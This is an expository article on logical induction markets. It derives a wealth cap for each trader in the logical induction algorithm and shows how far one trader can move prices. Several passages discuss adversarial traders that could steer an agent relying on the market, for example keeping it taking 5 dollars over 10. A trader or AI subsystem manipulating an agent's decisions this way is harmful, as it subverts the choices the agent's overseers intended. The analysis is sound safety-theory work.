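# How Much Influence a Single Trader Can Have in a Logical Induction Market

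## What is a logical induction market, and what is a trader in it?

Logical induction is a way of giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the probabilities as prices in a market where computer programs bet on which statements are true, and they require that no fast program can make unlimited money from these prices while risking a limited amount. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as an answer to the question of how an agent should weigh statements it has not yet proved.

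Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi could sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10 percent. This is logical uncertainty, because the person has all the information needed to find the digit but has not yet done the short computation. Uncertainty about a hidden coin toss is different, because no amount of thinking would reveal how the coin landed.

Ordinary probability theory allows uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Anything implies a mathematical truth, so "1+1=2" implies that the digit is a 7. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1+1=2, and can't assign it the 10 percent that seemed sensible.

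The usual argument for those rules is that only a reasoner who obeys probability theory is safe from every Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the reasoner but together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can set up a Dutch book against anyone who has not, so perfect safety requires knowing all mathematics. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, describes its requirement as a weakening of this one. It considers only bookmakers whose bets a fast program can produce, and it is violated only when a bookmaker's winnings grow without limit.

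### Shares, prices and proofs

Each sentence $\phi$ of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), has a share worth 1 dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$ the market posts a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 dollar for each sentence, and anyone may buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A price of 10 cents on "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" represents a probability of 10 percent. Formally, a market is any sequence of price lists $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \ldots$ that a program can compute, however the prices are chosen.

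Information about which sentences are true comes from a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of proved sentences each day and never withdraws one. Garrabrant and colleagues use as their standard example the process that has published, by day $n$, every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. This process publishes theorems in order of the length of their shortest proof, so it proves or refutes a claim about a far digit of pi very late.

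In the meantime, shares are valued using plausible worlds. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day $n$ if it agrees with propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") and makes every sentence proved by day $n$ true. This is a weak condition. Early on, the digit can be both a 7 and a 3 in a plausible world, because the deductive process has not yet proved that a digit has only one value. But even on day 1, no plausible world makes the digit both a 7 and not a 7. Worlds stop being plausible as theorems rule them out, and they never become plausible again. Some plausible worlds will always disagree about sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute.

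A good market should price claims sensibly before they are proved or disproved. For example, one claim might come up each day, each stating that a particular digit of pi is a 7, with the digits so far out that computing them would take astronomically long. If no quickly written rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a group of these digits in which 7 is more or less common than one in ten, then a logical inductor's price for each claim on the day it comes up converges to 10 cents, long before the deductive process settles the claim. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this and many similar results from a single condition on the prices. Stating that condition requires an exact definition of a trader.

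### Traders

A trader is a betting strategy. For each day $n$ it supplies an order of the form

$$T_n = \xi_1\,(\phi_1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_1)) + \cdots + \xi_k\,(\phi_k - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_k)).$$

In each bracket, the trader gets one share, $\phi_i$, and pays today's price, $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_i)$. The factor $\xi_i$ is the number of shares, which can be a fraction, or negative for a sale. A trader can sell shares it does not own, but then owes a dollar per share if the sentence turns out true.

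In an example from the 2016 paper, a trader buys 4 shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so the order costs $2.47. The order's value depends on the world. If 1+1=2 and Goldbach's conjecture are both true, the shares are worth 4 − 1 = 3 dollars and the trader gains 53 cents. If 1+1=2 is true and the conjecture is false, it gains $1.53. If 1+1=2 is false and the conjecture is true, it loses $6.47, and that world counts until the deductive process publishes "1+1=2".

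The numbers of shares have been fixed so far, but in general each $\xi_i$ is a function of all the prices from day 1 through today. The trader submits a rule, and the day's prices determine what it buys or sells. Rules may combine prices and fractions using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two values, and a form of division that keeps the denominator away from zero. For example, a simple rule compares a sentence $\phi$ with its double negation "not not $\phi$", which must have the same truth value. The trader buys $\mathbb{P}_n(\text{not not }\phi) - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ shares of $\phi$ and sells the same number of shares of the double negation. It therefore buys $\phi$ when $\phi$ is the cheaper of the two and sells $\phi$ when it is the more expensive, trading more shares when the price gap is larger.

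Every rule of this kind is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the order. Garrabrant and colleagues require continuity because of a problem related to the liar paradox. Formal arithmetic can express sentences about the market's own prices, since a program computes those prices. So there is a sentence $\chi$ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, $\chi$ is true and everyone should buy it, but if the price is 50 cents or more, $\chi$ is false and everyone should sell. Suppose a trader buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. This trader buys or sells at every price, so no price can balance the market.

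If a continuous trading rule buys at some prices and sells at others, it must trade nothing at some price in between. Say the trader buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one at 51 cents or more, and in between trades $100 \times (0.5 - p)$ shares at a price of $p$ dollars. It trades nothing at exactly 50 cents, so the market can settle on that price. Since $\chi$ is false at exactly 50 cents, selling there would be a certain gain, but a continuous rule that sells a full share at 50 cents also sells nearly a full share at 49.9999 cents, where $\chi$ is true and the sale loses money. In effect, the trader sees prices only to a finite number of decimal places. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each sentence on its own day converges to 50 cents, so closely that no fast trader can dependably profit by guessing which side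 of 50 cents it will fall on.

Continuity restricts strategies, but only mildly. *Market Logic I*, a later forum post that rebuilds the market without assuming classical logic, notes that continuous rules can approximate "buy below this price, sell above it" but can't match it exactly. The post allows a wider class of rules, called Kakutani maps, that do match it, but at the threshold price the trader has to accept any order between the full purchase and the full sale.

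Traders' computing time is also limited. A trader is efficiently computable if some program writes down its order for day $n$ in a number of steps polynomial in $n$, for instance at most $n^3$. Any polynomial is allowed, so no single limit covers all traders, and each trader gets more time on later days. The limit applies only to writing the order, so a trader can bet on a digit of pi that nobody will ever compute, provided that the sentence about it is quick to write. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework does not depend on the choice of polynomial time. A stricter limit, such as $n^2$ steps, would make the market faster to run, but the market would guard against fewer strategies.

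### Exploitation

Traders start with nothing and trade on credit. After day $n$, a trader's net worth in a world $\mathbb{W}$ is the cash it has taken in, minus the cash it has paid out, plus 1 dollar for every share it holds of a sentence true in $\mathbb{W}$ (and minus 1 dollar for every such share that it has sold). Written out,

$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) = \sum_{i \le n} \sum_j \xi_{i,j}\,\big(\mathbb{W}(\phi_{i,j}) - \mathbb{P}_i(\phi_{i,j})\big),$$

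where $\mathbb{W}(\phi)$ is 1 if $\phi$ is true in the world and 0 if not. Collect these numbers for every day $n$ and every world plausible on day $n$. The trader exploits the market if the collection has a lower bound and no upper bound.

The 2016 paper illustrates this with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader that buys one share a day. Suppose the deductive process publishes "1+1=2" on day 10. Through day 9, there are plausible worlds in which the sentence is false and the shares are worthless. In those worlds the trader is down 4.50 dollars on day 9, which is its largest loss. From day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is up 50 cents for each share it has bought, which comes to 5 dollars on day 10, 50 on day 100, and 500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed 4.50 dollars while its gains grow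 without limit.

If the market instead corrects itself on day 1,000 and charges the full dollar from then on, the trader keeps its $499.50 and earns nothing further. Its gains then have a ceiling, so it does not exploit the market, even though the price of a triviality was wrong for almost three years. Exploitation depends on what happens in the long run, so a trader can make a finite gain of any size without exploiting the market. Garrabrant and colleagues list the weak guarantees on the speed of convergence among the drawbacks of their algorithm.

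The gains do not have to be in cash either. Let $\phi$ be a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, and let a trader buy one share of it each day. If the price stays at 50 cents, then after $n$ days the trader has gained $n/2$ dollars in the plausible worlds where $\phi$ is true and lost $n/2$ dollars in the others. Its possible losses are unbounded, so it does not exploit the market. If the price instead starts at 50 cents and halves each day, the trader never spends more than 1 dollar in total, but after $n$ days it holds $n$ shares, each worth a dollar in the worlds where $\phi$ is true. This counts as exploitation, even though the shares never pay out in cash because $\phi$ is never proved. Both results follow directly from the definition of exploitation. Garrabrant and colleagues give another example, with two sentences of which the axioms prove "at least one is true" without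 proving either. Ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents cost 5 dollars, and once the deductive process has published "at least one is true", they are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor. The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The proof constructs one, called the logical induction algorithm (LIA). LIA simulates the traders, caps each trader's possible losses, scales down its bets, and then sets each day's prices in response to the traders' combined orders.

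### Adversarial traders

The market already includes adversarial traders. To build LIA, Garrabrant and colleagues list every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$, LIA runs each program that has joined by then for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid order in that time, the order stands, and otherwise the trader makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list. One buys the same false sentence every day, another trades sensibly until day one million and then stakes everything on a single claim, and another places exactly the orders that a clever saboteur would have chosen, if a fast program can produce them. These traders have no purposes, and "adversarial" is a label for whichever strategy on the list would do the most damage to whatever one cares about.

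*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is a forum post about agents that rely on such markets. A commenter on the post defends imagining a hostile trader as something like worst-case analysis, which people fall back on because the dynamics of a logical inductor are hard to analyse precisely. The commenter expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but calls that a difficult question.

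The logical induction criterion covers only trading strategies that can be computed in polynomial time, so a strategy that needs more time could well exploit the market. For the strategies it covers, the criterion rules out only unlimited gains at limited risk. It does not restrict any other effect of a trader's orders, including their effect on a price on a given day.

That omission matters if an agent uses the prices to make decisions. An agent choosing between two actions can look up the market's forecast for each and take the action with the better one. It can't ignore the traders, because the market gets its information from their bets. Another forum post, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, points out that traders can have facts about a computation before the logical inductor does. But a trader that moves a price may also change the agent's choice. *Two Major Obstacles* describes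 an agent that can take either 5 dollars or 10, and a logical inductor in which a single trader starts with most of the money. That trader's bets keep the agent taking the 5. *Market Logic I* observes more generally that a sufficiently wealthy trader can hold a price fixed by betting against any pressure that would shift it.

Both cases assume that the trader is already wealthy. In LIA, a trader starts with little wealth and has to gain the rest by trading in a market that no fast strategy can exploit. How wealthy can it get, how far can it then move a price, and is that ever enough to change what the agent does?

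## How much wealth can one trader gain?

The logical induction criterion allows a trader to profit as long as it doesn't exploit the market. Each efficiently computable trader must therefore have either bounded gains or unbounded losses. The bound on gains can be any finite amount. The trader that bought "1+1=2" at half price for 999 days made $499.50, but it could have made a million dollars in a market that satisfies the criterion.

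The logical induction criterion doesn't limit the gains of a trader whose losses are unlimited. Suppose a trader bets every day on a sentence such as "the $10^n$-th digit of pi is even", whose truth no fast program can guess better than chance. It buys one share a day at the market price of 50 cents, and the deductive process publishes the answer the next day, so each bet wins or loses 50 cents. If the digits behave like fair coins, the trader's net worth is a random walk, which eventually passes every level in both directions. The trader will be up 1,000 dollars at some point (typically after several million days) and down 1,000 dollars at another. It doesn't exploit the market, because its losses are also unlimited. This seems right, since 50 cents was the correct price.

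Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that profits in every round but doesn't exploit the market. Suppose the price of a sentence keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. The trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It earns 22 dollars in the first two rounds. In the third, before selling, it has spent 400 dollars on shares that are worthless in some plausible world, so in that world it is down 378 dollars. This possible loss grows about tenfold with each later round, without limit. A more careful trader, which never holds more than one share, also earns an unlimited sum from these swings but never risks more than the price of that share. Because the careful trader is efficiently computable, a logical inductor's prices can't keep swinging like this. The criterion therefore limits reckless traders only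 indirectly, through the careful ones that would profit from the same mistake.

### Budgets

LIA, the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, must handle reckless and careful traders together because the list of traders doesn't distinguish between them. It passes each trader through a subroutine called Budgeter, which limits the trader's possible losses to a budget of $b$ dollars.

On day $n$, Budgeter checks the trader's record, meaning the net worth of all the orders it has submitted so far. If the record has ever stood at $-b$ or lower in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter discards today's order and every later one. Otherwise it looks at the worlds plausible today in which the new order $T_n$ would lose money. For each such world $\mathbb{W}$ it computes

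$$\frac{b + \mathbb{W}\big(\sum_{i<n} T_i\big)}{-\mathbb{W}(T_n)},$$

which is the money the trader has left in that world divided by what the order would lose there. It multiplies the whole order by the smallest of these fractions, or leaves the order alone if none is below 1.

For example, suppose the budget is 10 dollars. In one plausible world, the trader is 4 dollars down, so it has 6 dollars left, and the new order would lose 12. In another, it is 5 dollars up, so it has 15 dollars, and the order would lose 20. The trader can cover 1/2 of the loss in the first world and 3/4 in the second. Budgeter uses the smaller fraction, so it halves the order.

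The record includes each order at the size the trader submitted, before any scaling, so Budgeter shrinks at most one order. If it has to shrink today's order, the full order would have taken the record below $-b$ in some plausible world, so Budgeter discards every order from tomorrow on. It also discards all later orders from a trader that stakes exactly all it has on an unproved sentence, even if the trader wins the bet. That order goes through at full size, but at the end of the day the record stands at $-b$ in some plausible world. A trader can therefore stay in the market only if it never stakes everything it has.

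Budgeter's shut-off can limit a trader's gains, as it does for the trader that buys one share of "1+1=2" a day at 50 cents. Until the proof appears on day 10, the trader's record falls by 50 cents a day in the worlds where the sentence is false. With a budget of 1 dollar, it reaches its limit on day 2, holding two shares. Those shares pay out on day 10 and leave it 1 dollar up, but it never trades again, however low the price stays. Budgets of 2, 3 and 4 dollars run out on days 4, 6 and 8. With a budget of 5 dollars, the trader is never shut off, because its record never falls below −4.50 dollars, and it goes on buying. A trader that has been shut off can't sell either, so it keeps the shares it held.

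A single budget for all traders would not work, because some traders need to go deep into debt before their bets pay off. LIA in effect runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, all at once. If a trader exploits a market, its losses have some limit, so any copy with a budget above that limit trades exactly as the original does and also exploits the market.

### Starting weights

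A second subroutine, TradingFirm, adds up the orders of all the copies. It numbers the efficiently computable traders 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. The combined order on day $n$ is

$$F_n = \sum_{k \ge 1}\sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, B^{k,b}_n,$$

where $B^{k,b}_n$ is trader $k$'s order after Budgeter has applied a budget of $b$. Trader $k$ can't trade before day $k$, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. There are still infinitely many budgets, but Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute a number $C_n$ so large that no trader active on day $n$ could have lost that much. All the copies with larger budgets submit the same order, and TradingFirm can add them together in one step.

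A copy's wealth is its budget plus its net gains so far, times its weight. Before it trades, that is $b \cdot 2^{-k-b}$ dollars. For trader 1, the copies with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4 dollars start with 25, 25, 18.75 and 12.5 cents, and all its copies together start with exactly 1 dollar. In general,

$$\sum_{b \ge 1} b \cdot 2^{-k-b} = 2^{-k} \cdot 2 = 2^{1-k},$$

so trader 2 starts with 50 cents, trader 5 with 6.25 cents, and trader 20 with about two millionths of a dollar. Adding $2^{1-k}$ over all $k$ gives 2 dollars, which is all the money that the traders have at the start.

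### Deriving a cap

Together with LIA's pricing rule, these starting amounts give an explicit cap on every trader's wealth. On day $n$, LIA's market maker finds prices at which the combined order $F_n$ gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. The traders' total gain through day $n$ is therefore at most $1/2 + 1/4 + \cdots + 2^{-n}$ dollars, which is less than 1 dollar.

Fix a day and a world that is plausible on that day, and write $G_{k,b}$ for the net gain in that world of trader $k$'s copy with budget $b$, before weighting. The copy's wealth is

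$$w_{k,b} = 2^{-k-b}\,(b + G_{k,b}).$$

Budgeter guarantees that $G_{k,b}$ is never below $-b$, so no copy's wealth is ever negative. Adding up all the copies gives

$$\sum_{k,b} w_{k,b} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{k,b} b \cdot 2^{-k-b}}_{=\,2} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{k,b} 2^{-k-b}\, G_{k,b}}_{<\,1} \;<\; 3.$$

If numbers that are never negative add up to less than 3, each of them is less than 3. So no copy's wealth reaches 3 dollars, on any day or in any plausible world, and neither does the combined wealth of all of one trader's copies. Putting $w_{k,b} < 3$ into the formula for wealth and solving for the gain gives

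$$G_{k,b} < 3 \cdot 2^{k+b} - b.$$

The table works this out for a few copies.

| Trader $k$ | Budget $b$ | Weight | Starting wealth | Gain before weighting is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 dollar | 1/4 | 25 cents | 11 dollars |
| 5 | 1 dollar | 1/64 | 1.6 cents | 191 dollars |
| 5 | 3 dollars | 1/256 | 1.2 cents | 765 dollars |
| 20 | 1 dollar | 1/2,097,152 | 0.00005 cents | 6,291,455 dollars |

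The cap also applies to a trader without a budget, provided its losses never reach $b$ dollars. Budgeter then leaves all the trader's orders unchanged, so from day $k$ on the trader gains the same amount as its budgeted copy.

The traders' total wealth is limited to 3 dollars, and it can shrink. If a trader keeps buying a false sentence and nobody sells, the price rises to 1 dollar and the trader's money goes to the market maker. Apart from the less than 1 dollar that the market maker gives away over all time, a trader can gain only what other traders lose.

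Suppose the coin-flip trader is trader 5, with a budget of 1 dollar. If it could bet on fair coins at 50 cents for as long as its money lasted, it would have a 1 in 192 chance of gaining 191 dollars before losing its own. The cap makes that gain impossible, and since the coins are still fair, the price must change. As the trader approached 191 dollars, the others would be almost out of money. Hardly anyone would be left to sell, so the trader's own buying would drive the price above 50 cents.

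### What the cap allows

One trader can own nearly all the money despite the cap. The cap keeps each trader's wealth below 3 dollars, but the total is also below 3 dollars, so one trader can have 2 dollars while all the others together have a few cents.

A single trader can hold most of the money from early on. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the numbered list of traders be computable and contain every efficiently computable trader at least once. Any of these traders can therefore be number 1, which gives it half of the starting money, and it can also appear again later in the list. If the same trader fills the first ten places, it starts with 99.9 percent of the money, and all ten of its entries are trading from day 10. LIA built on that list still satisfies the criterion, and the derivation of the cap does not change. The forum post *Two Major Obstacles* assumed a trader that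 starts with most of the money, and repeating a trader at the top of the list is one way to produce one.

A trader far down the list has to win nearly all its wealth through bets, but it doesn't need many wins. The 1-dollar copy of trader 20 starts with $2^{-21}$ dollars and can double its wealth 22 times, to 2 dollars, before another doubling would exceed the cap. In general, the 1-dollar copy of trader $k$ can double its wealth at most $k+2$ times. At even odds, a trader that stakes nearly everything on each bet and is always right nearly doubles its wealth each time. A low starting weight therefore delays a trader much less than one might expect from the tiny sums, as long as it keeps being right where the others are wrong.

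Only weighted wealth has a limit that applies to all traders. Before weighting, the cap on a trader's wealth doubles with each step down the list and roughly doubles with each extra dollar of budget.

The cap is also specific to LIA, and other logical inductors need not obey it. The logical induction criterion alone guarantees only that each trader with limited losses has some finite limit on its gains, and that limit can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose we take LIA's prices but set the price of "1+1=2" to 50 cents on each of the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days, so the new market still satisfies the criterion. But a trader that buys one share of "1+1=2" each day gains $500,000 and is never down more than $4.50. Changing the price for more days would increase the gain.

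LIA can't make a mistake of that size against a trader near the top of the list. If the buyer of "1+1=2" is trader 5, it starts on day 5, holds five shares by day 9, and is at most $2.50 down. A $3 budget therefore never limits its trades, and its gain must stay below $765. It gains 50 cents on every share, so LIA can charge 50 cents on fewer than 1,530 of the days from day 5 on. If the same buyer were trader 20, it would start after the proof and never be down, so a $1 budget would be enough. Its gain would have to stay below $6,291,455, so the mistake could last about 8,000 times as long.

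### Families of traders

A single program could write out a series of traders, each risking at most 1 dollar, where the $k$-th trader has a target gain of $k$ dollars. The logical induction criterion puts a finite limit on each trader's gain, but that doesn't obviously prevent all of them from reaching their targets.

A lemma on parametric traders by Garrabrant and colleagues limits the gains of a series of traders against any logical inductor. It applies when one fast program can run the whole series at once. This requires that a program can quickly write out each trader's code, that all the traders obey the same polynomial time limit, and that the $k$-th trader makes no trade before day $k$. The traders then can't all keep their losses within 1 dollar while the $k$-th has a plausible gain of $k$ dollars or more.

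The proof supposes that such a series exists and pools its traders. The pool places half of the orders of member 2, a quarter of those of member 8, an eighth of those of member 24, and in general a fraction $2^{-j}$ of those of member $j \cdot 2^j$. It can lose at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar. But member $j \cdot 2^j$ gains at least $j \cdot 2^j$ dollars in some plausible world, so its share contributes at least $j$ dollars to the pool. Even if all the other members lose everything in that world, the pool gains at least $j-1$ dollars. This holds for every $j$, so the pool has unlimited gains at a risk of 1 dollar. It is also efficiently computable, because one fast program can run the whole series, so it would exploit the market.

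Garrabrant and colleagues use the lemma to show that the price of a sentence nobody can refute, such as an undecidable one, doesn't approach zero. Let member $k$ buy up to $k+1$ shares of the sentence whenever the price is below $1/(k+1)$ dollars. It spends at most 1 dollar, and if it buys all its shares, it gains at least $k$ dollars in the worlds where the sentence is true. If the price fell towards zero, every member would buy its full number of shares, which the lemma rules out. The price must therefore stay above some positive floor in the long run.

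The lemma limits wealth only weakly. It implies that some member of the series misses its target, but it doesn't show which one or set a single cap for all of them. Gains could still grow without limit along a series if the big winners were rare and no fast rule could find them, because a pool would then give them too little weight. In LIA, each member has a cap set by its place on the list, and these caps also grow along the series.

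### Money tied up in open bets

The cap limits how rich a trader can get, and open bets limit how quickly. Budgeter scales down each order so that, in every plausible world, the trader can lose no more than the money it has left there. A trader can therefore stake its winnings on a new bet only when it has them in every plausible world.

Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 dollar spends 90 cents on nine shares of a sentence $\phi$ at 10 cents each. In the worlds where $\phi$ is true it now has 9.10 dollars, and in the others it has 10 cents. If it next bets on an unrelated sentence, it can risk only 10 cents, because the new bet might lose in a world where $\phi$ is false. A proof of $\phi$ would free the whole 9.10 dollars by making the other worlds implausible. The trader can also free some money without a proof by selling its shares. If the price of $\phi$ rises to 50 cents and it sells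 all nine, it has 4.60 dollars in every plausible world.

A trader can run out of money while it waits for its bets to pay off, even if every bet is sure to make a profit. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader spends 1 dollar every day on shares that it is sure to sell for 2 dollars, but it sells the shares bought on day $n$ only on day $4n$. By day $n$ it has spent $n$ dollars and collected about $n/2$, so its net worth is about $-n/2$ in a world where its unsold shares are worthless. Every bet doubles its money, but there is no limit on its losses, so it doesn't exploit the market. In LIA, these losses would stop the trader's copies one after another. By the end of day 39 the trader is 21 dollars down, and every copy with a budget of 21 dollars or less has reached its limit and can't make the sales that would have brought in its profits. The copies that can still trade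 have about one two-millionth of the trader's original weight.

A trader can avoid this by waiting to get its money back before betting again. It then bets on day 1, sells on day 4, bets the proceeds, sells on day 16, and so on. By day 1,048,576 it has completed ten bets, and if it staked nearly everything each time, it has multiplied its wealth by almost 1,024. Trader 20 can't place its first bet before day 20, so at this pace its 1-dollar copy would need about 350 trillion days to complete the 22 doublings that the cap allows.

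Other bets can take even longer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can bound, for every theorem, the time a logical inductor needs to bring the theorem's price permanently above, say, 99 cents. Whatever computable function a trader uses to estimate the wait, some theorems it buys early may take longer, both to be proved and to reach a good selling price.

But a trader can get around the limit on restaking. In the example with nine shares, the trader has 9.10 dollars in the worlds where $\phi$ is true, and Budgeter lets it risk nearly all of that on a bet that can lose only in those worlds. The trader can make such a bet on another sentence $\psi$ by buying shares of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" and selling just enough shares of $\phi$ to cover the cost. If $\phi$ is false, all these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even on the bet. If $\phi$ is true, the trader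 wins or loses depending on $\psi$. As each new $\psi$ is settled, the trader can put any winnings into the next such bet, so its wealth in the worlds where $\phi$ is true can keep growing towards the cap, even if the deductive process never settles $\phi$.

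## How far can one trader move a price?

A trader's price impact is the difference between the market price and what the price would be without that trader. It depends on the trader's wealth and on the opposing demand, which is the orders from other traders that a price move has to overcome. A trader with far less than a cent can set a price by itself if there is no opposing demand. Even a trader that owns most of the money in LIA may be unable to push a price to 90 cents if opposing demand is strong.

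### How LIA sets prices

A subroutine called MarketMaker sets LIA's prices. On day $n$, it takes the traders' combined order $F_n$ and searches for prices at which the purchases and sales of each sentence cancel out.

To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a way of adjusting any list of prices. Write $D_\phi(p)$ for the number of shares of $\phi$ that the combined order buys at the prices $p$, which is negative if it sells. The adjustment replaces the price of each sentence by

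$$\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p_\phi + D_\phi(p))\big).$$

For example, if the traders would buy 0.2 shares of $\phi$ at 40 cents, the new price is 60 cents. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, but it moves the price in the right direction, and the cut-offs keep the price between 0 and 1. Because every trading rule is continuous, the adjustment is continuous too, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem applies. The theorem states that any continuous map from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. Here the cube has one dimension for each sentence that appears in the orders, and the fixed point is a list of prices that the adjustment doesn't change.

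At such a fixed point, the total demand for each sentence is zero unless its price is 0 or 1 dollar. The price must be 1 dollar if the traders buy the sentence on balance and 0 if they sell it, because otherwise the adjustment would have raised or lowered it further. Nobody can profit by buying a share for a dollar or selling one for nothing, so the combined order makes no profit in any world.

MarketMaker only approximates the fixed point. It tries lists of fractional prices one after another and stops at the first list where the combined order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Added up over the days, these gains are the "less than 1 dollar" used to derive the wealth cap. MarketMaker doesn't use proofs, so the worlds it checks include ones that the deductive process has already ruled out, and a theorem's price becomes high only because some traders buy it.

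A sentence that nobody orders gets a price of 0. Other sentences may have several fixed points. Suppose the only trader in $\phi$ follows the trend and orders $p - 0.5$ shares, so it buys above 50 cents and sells below. A price of 50 cents is a fixed point because the trader's demand there is zero, but prices of 0 and 1 dollar are fixed points too. The order in which MarketMaker searches, not the trader's wealth, determines which one LIA ends up near.

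### A sentence that nobody else trades

Suppose that trader 50 places a single order in its life, for $0.9 - p$ shares of a sentence $\phi$ at a price of $p$ dollars, and that nobody else trades $\phi$. The order can lose at most about 20 cents before weighting, so Budgeter leaves it unchanged in every copy of the trader. The weights of the copies add up to $2^{-50}$. The weighted order therefore gains

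$$2^{-50}\,(0.9-p)(1-p) \ \text{ if } \phi \text{ is true}, \qquad 2^{-50}\,(p-0.9)\,p \ \text{ if } \phi \text{ is false}.$$

If the trader places the order on day 50, MarketMaker allows a gain of up to $2^{-50}$ dollars. Neither product of brackets exceeds 0.9 at any price between 0 and 1, so MarketMaker can set any price in that range, as long as the orders for other sentences roughly balance. For the same order on day 60, the limit is $2^{-60}$ dollars, so neither product may exceed $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. The price must therefore lie between about 0.891 and 0.901.

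Trader 50 starts with about two quadrillionths of a dollar. Without its order, the price of $\phi$ would be 0, so its price impact is about 90 cents. By the same calculation, the price is in the same range for trader $k$ on day $k+10$, however small its wealth, and is within a thousandth of a cent of 90 cents by day $k+20$. The trader pays almost nothing, because it buys no shares at exactly 90 cents. It could hold the prices of a thousand such sentences at 90 cents for as long as nobody else traded them.

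A larger order moves the price sooner. If trader 50 orders $2^{50}$ times as many shares on day 50, Budgeter cuts the purchase to what the trader can afford. At a price of $p$, the trader's $2^{-49}$ dollars buy $2^{-49}/p$ shares, which would gain $2^{-49}(1-p)/p$ if $\phi$ is true. MarketMaker allows this gain only if $(1-p)/p$ is at most 1/2, so the price is at least about 67 cents on the trader's first day.

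LIA's list contains every efficiently computable trader, so every sentence eventually attracts competing traders. But only the first $n$ traders are active on day $n$, and the next one to trade $\phi$ may have much less weight. Suppose trader 60 joins with an order for $0.3 - p$ shares. Trader 50 has 1,024 times as much weight, so the two orders balance at a price of 0.8994 dollars. Trader 60 could pull the price down further with a much larger order, but only as far as its wealth allows.

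### Pushing against other traders

Now suppose that the other traders would hold the price of $\phi$ at 0.30 dollars, and that they sell 10 more shares per dollar of price rise, or one share for every 10 cents. (All amounts here are after weighting.) A trader that pushes the price up to $p$ must buy everything they sell, which is $10(p - 0.30)$ shares at $p$ dollars each. It therefore needs

$$10\,p\,(p - 0.30)$$

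dollars, and it loses all of them if $\phi$ turns out false. If 30 percent is the right probability for $\phi$, each share is worth 30 cents on average, so the trader's expected loss is $10(p-0.30)^2$.

| Price to reach | Shares to buy | Cost | Expected loss if 30 percent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 dollars | 0.10 dollars |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 dollar | 0.40 dollars |
| 0.70 | 4 | 2.80 dollars | 1.60 dollars |
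| 0.90 | 6 | 5.40 dollars | 3.60 dollars |

A trader with 1 dollar can push the price to 0.50. No trader in LIA can push it to 0.90 against this opposition, because that costs 5.40 dollars and every trader's wealth stays below 3 dollars. A trader with nearly 3 dollars could push the price only to about 0.72.

The purchase moves the price on one day only. LIA's prices balance each day's new orders, so the shares that the trader bought yesterday don't hold up the price today. If the others place the same order again, the trader has to buy again. The trader with 1 dollar stakes all of it to hold the price at 50 cents for one day, so Budgeter discards its later orders. It could have held the price at 40 cents for two days.

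The other traders can run out of money as well. Someone who sells a share at 90 cents loses 10 cents if the sentence is true. Suppose the opponents have 20 cents between them. They can sell at most two shares at that price, and a trader with 1.80 dollars can buy both and hold the price at 90 cents. In general, a trader with wealth $w$ can hold a price of $w/(w+h)$ against opponents who stake their entire wealth $h$ on the other side. So a trader with 90 percent of the money can hold a price at 90 cents even when everyone else bets all their money on the other side.

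### A market of Kelly bettors

In the last example, the price equalled one side's share of the money. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market where a similar rule holds whatever the traders believe. In each round, the traders bet on one event and learn the outcome before the next round begins.

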